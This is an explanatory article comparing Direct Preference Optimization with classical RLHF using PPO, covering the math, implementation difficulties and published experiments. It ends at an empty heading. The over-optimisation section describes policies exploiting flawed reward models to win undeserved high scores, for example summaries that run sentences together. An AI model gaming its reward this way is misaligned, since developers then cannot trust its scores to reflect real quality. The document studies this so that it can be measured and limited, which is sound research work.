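# Direct Preference Optimization compared with classical RLHF: cost, effectiveness and known limits

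## How classical RLHF trains a model from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it late in training to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on the same kind of judgements without reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler substitute and derived it from RLHF's equations, so a comparison of the two has to start with those equations.

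People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, and both methods rely on this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train behaviour that a person can recognise but perhaps not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. About an hour of this was enough to teach a new behaviour. The researchers also found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores. For text, Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

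### From demonstrations to a reward model

The standard example of classical RLHF is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained these models in three stages with the help of about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI had the contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to predict those answers word by word. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference model until training ends.

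In the second stage, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, most of them from SFT models. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen (better) answer and a rejected (worse) one. OpenAI then trained a reward model on these pairs. The reward model was a copy of an SFT model with its last layer changed to output a single number, the reward, instead of next-word probabilities.

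Nobody had told the reward model what number any answer deserved; the contractors had only said which answer they liked more. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 under which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta r), \qquad \Delta r = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

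Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, that it is preferred. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. As with Elo, only the differences matter, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions. The derivation of DPO later relies on this fact.

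The reward model's training loss asks it to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs. The loss for a pair is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. The pairs that the reward model still ranks the wrong way round therefore have the most effect on its training.

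The resulting reward model predicts human preferences only roughly. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a test with groups of contractors, reward models predicted the choices of the people whose comparisons they were trained on about 72% of the time, and the choices of people outside the training group about 70% of the time.

### The objective and one step of PPO

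The third stage improves the policy against the reward model, and in InstructGPT it used about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all. (The human feedback in "reinforcement learning from human feedback" has, by this point, mostly already happened.) The policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

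The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the answers $y$ that the policy generates for the prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL divergence measures that drift as the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) scales the penalty. With beta at 0.05, an answer that is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model (a log ratio of 10) incurs a penalty of 0.5, which is subtracted from its reward.

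A developer cannot run ordinary gradient descent on this expression, because text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) and no gradient flows back through the act of picking one. The usual solution is reinforcement learning. Classical RLHF uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). For a language model, PPO uses four networks: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, 2023). Only the policy and the value model change during training. One step runs as follows.

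1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer one score, which counts as reward for the answer's last token.
3. Every token also receives its share of the KL penalty: beta times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of that token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, print one such trace from a model that summarises Reddit posts. The reward model's score of 4.50 sits at the end, and the other tokens carry only their KL penalties.
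4. The value model estimates, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is the amount by which the actual outcome beat that estimate. If the value model predicted 3 and the rest of the answer brought in 4, the advantage is +1. (Implementations usually blend real and predicted rewards here, because the real ones are noisy.)
5. The optimiser makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, up to a limit. It also corrects the value model towards the rewards that actually came in.

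The limit in the last step is what gives PPO its name. For each token $t$ the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. With $\epsilon$ at its usual value of 0.2, a good token that had a probability of 10% gains nothing further once it has reached 12%. This matters because PPO reuses each batch for several updates, and without a brake those updates can wreck the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

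Clipping and the KL penalty in the objective both limit how much the policy changes. Clipping limits how far it moves in a single step from where it was at the start of that step, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run.

The procedure worked well for InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model is a fairer measure of what the human comparisons added. OpenAI also mixed some ordinary next-word training into the third stage to limit the drop in scores on standard language tests, but this made little difference to the contractors' preferences.

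### Over-optimisation and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those in its training data. A policy that drifts far enough from those answers will find odd ones to which the reward model gives undeserved high scores. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied, whereas training on reward alone would push it towards a single high-scoring reply.

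Over-optimisation occurs when further training against an imperfect measure of quality makes true quality worse. To measure it without paying for many human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then trained policies against those smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

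This happened in two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model. Those runs scored higher on the training objective than the others, but their policies had moved very far from the reference model (KL divergences of around 50 and 85), and their summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred these summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

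Those runs used a KL penalty, with beta at 0.05, so the penalty doesn't guarantee protection. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup it acted much like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Still, it suggests that the penalty limits how much a developer relies on the reward model but doesn't fix the reward model itself.

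### Where the training answers come from

Training is offline when it uses a fixed set of answers and online when the model writes new answers as training goes on. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) accordingly classes PPO as an online method and DPO as an offline one. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model in training, or from a very recent copy of it. "Online" and "on-policy" overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. If a developer samples preference pairs from the SFT model and then runs DPO on them, the training is offline, but the pairs are on-policy at the first update and become slightly more outdated with each later one.

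Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a later development, keeps the online part of classical RLHF but removes PPO's value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the others in the group. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, identify GRPO as the algorithm behind R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this model in January 2025, having trained it by reinforcement learning with no SFT stage.

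Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as a unit test for a program or the known answer to a maths problem. Lambert and Timbers trace the acronym to the work on Tülu 3, an open model from November 2024. Such a check leaves less room for over-optimisation than a learned score does, but a weak unit test will still pass bad code, and much of what people ask of an assistant has no such check.

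### Why PPO was hard to reproduce

In early 2023 the method was public, but many groups outside the large laboratories still could not get it to work. In July of that year, Zheng and colleagues complained that open-source implementations were lacking and that the algorithm was so sensitive to its settings that the cost of trial and error kept researchers away. In their plain PPO runs, the training loss settled and the reward rose, yet neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers any better. The two most obvious measures therefore gave no warning of failure. Answer length, KL divergence and perplexity (roughly, how unpredictable the text is to the model) were more informative.

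*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes other runs that were lost after the model suddenly started refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence. The researchers responded by training with three random seeds and keeping the best model.

Much of the trouble came from details that papers tended to leave out. Huang and colleagues list more than 20. For example, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be off in PPO. Otherwise a token's "old" and "new" probabilities differ before any update, and the ratio in the clipped objective is wrong from the start. A common shortcut also uses the end-of-text marker as padding, which hides the marker from the SFT loss, so the trained model often fails to stop. Huang and colleagues also blame slow training and the difficulty of judging answers to open-ended instructions, which is why they chose short summaries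 for their own attempt. Their models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, but they reported this in March 2024, ten months after DPO had offered a way to avoid PPO.

### Three views of DPO and RLHF

Researchers have since defended three views of how the methods compare. Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO does the same job with fewer resources, because training with one classification loss on the preference pairs optimizes the same objective as training a reward model and then running PPO. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO performed better when both methods learned from the same data. This supports a second view, that a separate reward model with reinforcement learning gives better results and can justify the extra resources. The third view is that the source of the training answers matters most, especially whether they are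 newly generated by the model being trained or come from an old, fixed collection, and that the choice of algorithm is secondary.

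## The case for DPO: the same objective without reinforcement learning

The policy that best satisfies PPO's objective has an exact formula, but nobody can use it to generate text because it contains a sum over every possible answer to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this sum cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, as a preference pair does. A developer can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

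Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, named the DPO paper one of two runners-up for the main prize at a machine-learning conference that had received 13,300 submissions. A few weeks later, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute* that he had felt like giving the authors a standing ovation. He explained that, given a language model, one can work out which reward function that model is best at maximising, so a single network can serve as both the language model and the reward model.

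### Deriving the loss in four steps

The derivation starts from the objective that PPO maximises. For a single prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$, with the KL divergence written out as an average, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, one can split the log ratio in two and take the reward into the second part:

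$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\big(e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second logarithm contains the reference model's probability of an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. These products are positive, but they don't in general add up to 1, so they aren't yet a probability distribution. Dividing each by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into one:

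$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ when written in terms of $\pi^*$. Only the KL term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$.

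Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and beta is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Optimal probability | Log ratio, optimal to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.17 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.04 | −1.55 |

The products add up to 1.733, which is $Z$, and dividing each by it gives the optimal probabilities. This optimal mixture of answers scores 0.55 after subtracting the KL penalty. Always giving answer A would score only 0.31, a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, and the unchanged reference model scores 0.30 with no penalty. Beta controls how far the policy shifts from the reference model toward answers with higher rewards. At a beta of 5, the probabilities would be about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15, close to the reference model. At 0.1, the probability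 of A would be more than 99.99%.

Earlier researchers had already derived this formula, but it is hard to use because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. Computing $Z$ took one addition here, but it is infeasible for a real model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens each.

The second step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

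$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

One can now start with a policy and read off the reward for which it would be the best, rather than start with a reward and look for the best policy. The subtitle of the 2023 paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this. The first term on the right, beta times the log ratio, is the implicit reward. The second term still contains the troublesome sum.

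It goes away in the third step, when the expression for the reward enters the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same number for both, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\Big)$$

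We can check this against the table, where the log ratios of A and B are 0.45 and −0.55. Each is 0.55 (the logarithm of $Z$) below the answer's true reward, but the difference between them is 1.00, the same as the difference between the rewards, and calculating it doesn't require $Z$.

The method depends on this cancellation. The remaining terms are probabilities that a language model can compute for a given answer in one forward pass. If people had scored single answers out of ten, $Z$ would not cancel, and any loss built on the same formula would need its value for every prompt. The method also works with rankings of more than two answers, such as those the InstructGPT contractors made. Rafailov and colleagues show that $Z$ also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings.

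For the last step, put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where the unknown optimal policy stood. Its implicit reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Training should make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

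This is the reward model's loss from classical RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. In classical RLHF, a developer fits a reward and then searches for the policy that is best under it. DPO defines the reward through its best policy, so fitting the reward also produces that policy and no search is needed. The loss has no separate term for the KL penalty, but includes it through beta and the reference model's probabilities.

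### The loss in code and its gradient

The loss takes three lines of code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Its four inputs are log probabilities of whole answers, each calculated by summing the log probabilities of the answer's tokens.

```python
reward_c = beta * (logp_c_policy - logp_c_ref)   # chosen answers
reward_r = beta * (logp_r_policy - logp_r_ref)   # rejected answers
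loss = -F.logsigmoid(reward_c - reward_r).mean()
```

DPO does not generate text during training. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert points out that a developer can compute the reference model's log probabilities once and store them, because that model is frozen.

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the model. With $w$ for the weight that a pair receives, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[w\, \nabla_\theta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)$$

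The optimiser steps against the gradient, so each pair pushes the policy towards its chosen answer and away from its rejected one. Each pair's weight lies between 0 and 1. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every weight is 0.5. When the chosen answer's implicit reward is higher by 1, the weight falls to 0.27, and when it is higher by 3, the weight is about 0.05. If the rejected answer's is higher by 3, the weight is 0.95. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore affect training most, and a pair's effect fades as the model learns it.

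"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.01, and the trained policy gives them 0.002 and 0.005. The policy would still write the rejected answer more often. But the chosen answer's probability has doubled and the other's has halved, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, and with beta at 1 it predicts the human choice with 80% confidence. At a beta of 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have to rise by a factor of about 22,000 to give it a lead of 1 in implicit reward. In answers a few hundred tokens long, that amounts to changing each token's probability by a few per cent.

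Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the weight is important, because unlikelihood training, a simpler method without it, broke down. That method just raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A log probability has no lower limit, so the training can keep pushing the rejected answer down indefinitely. When the researchers tried it on summaries of Reddit posts, the model filled them with the word "when", repeated dozens of times. DPO's weight makes this push fade, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and Lambert warns that both probabilities can fall together.

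Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling two answers per prompt from the reference model, having people mark the better one, and minimising the loss on the resulting pairs. Most developers would rather reuse a public dataset, whose answers may come from a model they don't have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the chosen answers and use the resulting model as the reference, to bring it closer to the unknown source of the data.

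### How general the method is

Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper implies that writing the reward as a log ratio does not restrict which reward-based preferences DPO can learn. It treats two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same human choices and have the same optimal policy, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change how the answers compare. The theorem shows that every set of equivalent rewards contains one that equals $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some model $\pi$, provided that beta is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, as language models normally do.

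The proof takes the reward from the second step of the derivation and subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. In the example with three answers, this turns the rewards 1, 0 and −1 into 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each family has only one member of this form. Training a reward model on pairs cannot distinguish between members of the same family, so using only this one loses nothing.

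The DPO paper uses the same result to explain part of PPO's instability. Rewards may be high for every answer to an easy prompt and low for every answer to a hard one. This doesn't affect which policy is best, but it makes the gradient noisy unless the typical reward for each prompt is subtracted. PPO estimates that typical reward with a value model, which is itself hard to train. Some earlier projects instead subtracted the score of a single human-written answer, which is a crude estimate. DPO's implicit reward needs no such correction.

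The 2023 derivation still differed from PPO in treating a whole answer as a single choice, whereas PPO treats every token as a choice with its own advantage. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) repeated the derivation token by token and arrived at the same loss. The value of the starting position replaces $Z$, and it also cancels because both answers start from the same prompt. They conclude that DPO can represent any reward that credits tokens separately, again up to changes that don't affect the optimal policy. The token-level view also had some practical use. Adding a simple beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers instead of committing to one token at a time, improved the DPO policy's results.

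"Some model" in Theorem 1 means any probability distribution, and a real network with a fixed number of parameters can't represent every distribution. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimum if their policies and reward models cover the same set of reward functions. Other papers examine what goes wrong when such conditions fail. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) covers policies too limited to express the true reward, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) covers cases where RLHF's own optimal policy contradicts a human preference.

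*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes three other methods from around the same time as DPO that also avoid reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF pushes the log probability of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one by a fixed margin. RRHF has a reward model rank several answers and then trains the policy to reproduce the order, while PRO learns from longer human rankings. As the survey presents them, none of the three losses contains a reference model, so they have no equivalent of RLHF's KL penalty. Of the four methods, only DPO comes with a proof that links it to the RLHF objective.

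### The sentiment experiment

The derivation describes the best possible policy, which actual training might not come close to. Rafailov and colleagues therefore began with a task on which they could measure success exactly. They trained GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews, given the first two to eight tokens of each review. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs per opening.

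The experiment included 22 training runs, covering DPO, PPO, unlikelihood training and SFT on the chosen answers, with different settings for how far each policy could move from the reference model. Each policy's average true reward and KL divergence from the reference model were measured every 100 steps. Both measures were needed because a policy can usually gain a little more reward by moving much further from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence.

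DPO also beat PPO runs that used the classifier itself as their reward and so had no reward-model errors to exploit. A perfect optimiser with access to the true reward would by definition get the most reward possible at each KL divergence, so DPO could at best have tied with it. The experiment therefore measures how far PPO fell short of its own objective. The researchers had made some effort to prevent this by normalising the rewards and tuning an off-the-shelf implementation. The finding only covers PPO as one group could run it in 2023, on a small model with a very simple goal.

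### Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. The DPO and PPO policies started from the same SFT model. The human preferences came from an earlier OpenAI project, in which contractors compared summaries from a different but similarly trained model. GPT-4 then judged each policy's summaries against human-written ones.

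DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Higher temperatures, which make the output more random, hurt PPO much more than DPO. At the highest temperatures tested, PPO's win rate could drop to that of the original GPT-J. SFT on the chosen summaries alone hardly improved on the starting model, which suggests that DPO learned from the contrast with the rejected ones.

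A four-point lead is small given how much GPT-4's judgments depend on the wording of its prompt. In a direct comparison between the two policies, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better. Asking for concision as well raised the figure to 54%, enough to change which method won. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because, they said, the first led GPT-4 to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people do.

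The researchers also asked 25 volunteers, mostly students at their own university, to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's. The volunteers preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The 95% margin of error would be about six points either way if all the judgements were independent, but it is somewhat wider because two people judged most of the pairs. Two people looking at the same pair agreed 65% of the time, and GPT-4 with the second prompt agreed with people 67% of the time.

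The volunteers' other judgements suggest that PPO was a weak opponent. They preferred the plain SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, so PPO training had achieved only a modest gain over its starting point. (Later comparisons with better-tuned PPO came out differently.)

The researchers then tested both policies on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which were not in the preference training data. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%, or 31% and 23% at a slightly higher temperature. PPO did worse even though it had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which DPO cannot use. Rafailov and colleagues call this initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO. Both policies did much worse on news than on Reddit posts, and the test covered only summarising.

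### Dialogue without a working PPO model

The last experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations. Each ends in two answers from an unnamed language model, with a label for the one a person preferred. No matching SFT model was available, so the researchers ran SFT on Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the preferred answers, and then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the preferred ones in the test set.

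The dialogue comparison lacks a working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base Pythia-2.8B model. They used best-of-128 sampling instead, which they considered a rough proxy for PPO, partly because of how the methods had compared on summaries. In this method, the SFT model writes 128 answers to each question, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. This shows what the reward model can contribute without reinforcement learning, but the method is far too slow for everyday use. DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better, and was the only practical method to improve on the dataset's chosen answers. The experiment couldn't show whether a working PPO model would have matched best-of-128 on dialogue.

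The dataset's own answers were also sometimes a weak baseline. Asked "what is 7 plus 2", the DPO model answered nine, then invented an "arithmetic-prefix method" for memorising numbers. The human-preferred answer in the dataset was 11, and GPT-4 chose it as the better response, calling it direct and accurate.

None of the models in these experiments had more than 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left larger ones to future work. Developers soon trained larger models with DPO, and Ng's letter mentions Mistral's Mixtral as a strong example. The claim that DPO needs almost no tuning took longer to confirm. The 2023 experiments used a beta of 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries, without a serious search for better values. But Lambert recalls that other groups needed until about the autumn of that year to find the data and settings that made DPO work for them, with models such as Zephyr-Beta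 and Tülu 2.

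## The case for keeping a reward model and reinforcement learning

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues cite comparisons from universities, companies and open-source developers that suggest classical RLHF works better than DPO, and they examine why. The result is puzzling because processing data can destroy information but never create it (the data-processing inequality). A reward model therefore contains no information about people's preferences that its training pairs lack, and it may lose some. Generating new answers adds none either, because the reward model, rather than a person, labels them. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, so by this reasoning it should do at least as well as classical RLHF.

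DPO and RLHF can provably share an optimum, which makes it harder to explain why reinforcement learning would have an advantage. Two familiar arguments for reinforcement learning don't explain that advantage. One is that practice lets a learner, such as a robot, see its own mistakes and learn to recover from them, but a language model can't take back a token it has already written. The other is that the reward can be a much smaller function than the policy, but RLHF developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy.

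### A comparison with one optimiser

Comparing offline DPO with PPO changes both the algorithm and the training answers. Swamy and colleagues avoided this by using DPO throughout. They worked with Reddit summaries and Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first policy with ordinary offline DPO on human preference pairs. For the second, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. The SFT policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair for DPO. This amounts to one round of iterative DPO, in which a developer repeats DPO on new answers from the latest model, labelled by a reward model or other judge.

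Both policies took the same number of training steps with the same settings. When GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 posts, the policy trained through the reward model had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline DPO policy. A round of this training that started from the finished DPO policy also improved that policy without new human labels, and by more than a second pass over the original pairs did. The improvement also appeared when the researchers measured how well the policy fitted the human choices, with a penalty for drift from the reference model, so it didn't depend only on GPT-4o's judgments. They had spent a lot of time tuning the offline DPO baseline, and its scores were well above those in earlier work.

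These runs support keeping a reward model and generating new answers. But none of them used PPO, so they provide no evidence that PPO uses those answers better than DPO does.

### Explanations that fell short

Before proposing their own explanation, Swamy and colleagues considered five others. Some researchers hold that feedback on a model's own answers is more useful than feedback on old ones. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't identify a mechanism. The labels on the new answers come from a reward model that was trained on the old ones, and with unlimited computing power one could work out the best policy for that reward model without sampling any answers.

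The KL penalty is a more concrete possible explanation for the gap. PPO measures it on answers the policy writes. DPO's loss includes the reference model's probabilities only for answers in the dataset, so the policy can drift on all other answers without affecting the loss. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, and cite a proof that DPO therefore needs pairs covering a wider range of answers. But earlier attempts to add a KL penalty to DPO, measured on newly generated answers, closed only part of the gap. In Swamy and colleagues' own comparison, both policies had the same form of regularisation.

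The researchers nearly tripled the training set by generating further pairs for the prompts in the SFT dataset, and the win rate barely changed. This is evidence against the idea that new answers help by adding redundant data, which can make a problem easier to solve, just as a few extra numbers make a Sudoku easier without changing its solution. If new answers helped in this way, adding more should have helped more.

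Reward models might instead make better use of varied data, since the human comparisons covered summaries from many models. Swamy and colleagues tested this on a narrow dataset, in which the SFT policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. A round that started from the finished DPO policy still improved it, which is evidence against the explanation. But a round that started from the SFT policy only roughly matched offline DPO. The researchers found this unsurprising, because the reward model was just relabelling the kind of summary that GPT-4o had already labelled. The near tie suggests that part of the lead in the main experiment came from replacing other models' answers with the policy's own. This fits the view that the source of the training answers matters more than the algorithm.

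The remaining possibility was that reward models generalise better than policies. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of reward on the same pairs: an ordinary reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and a version of the implicit reward without the reference model. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices best and DPO's implicit reward predicted them worst. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. So reward models did generalise better, but it was still unclear why, since all three started from the same network and were trained on the same data.

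### Why judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that the cause is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. They illustrate the difference with a maze. A few comparisons, each marking a route that reaches the exit as better than one that doesn't, are enough to learn what counts as success. Learning to walk the maze takes far more comparisons, because the learner has to work out from them which way to turn at every junction.

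Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. If the true reward is simple, a modest number of preference pairs can therefore be enough to train a good reward model, even though the same pairs don't contain enough information to determine the policy. Reinforcement learning then optimizes the policy against that reward model, which limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all the policies the network can represent, including many that fit the pairs but aren't optimal for any simple reward.

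On this account, the two-stage route adds the assumption that the reward is simple, but no new information, and it does better when that assumption is true. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training on the pairs would produce the same policy as RLHF if one could confine it to this smaller set of policies, provided the networks can represent the solutions involved. They know of no practical way to do this except to train a reward model and optimise against it.

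DPO also learns a reward, but this implicit reward is a sum of terms for individual tokens. The right probability for a token depends on everything that could follow it, so the policy has to learn how promising each unfinished answer is, while an ordinary reward model only has to score finished ones. A policy and its implicit reward are equivalent in theory, but finding the best policy for a reward is much harder than computing the implicit reward of a policy. The first requires reinforcement learning, while the second requires only subtracting log probabilities.

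There is some direct evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. At picking the best of several summaries, reward models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as those of the same size, and much larger ones did no better.

### Cases in which the advantage should disappear

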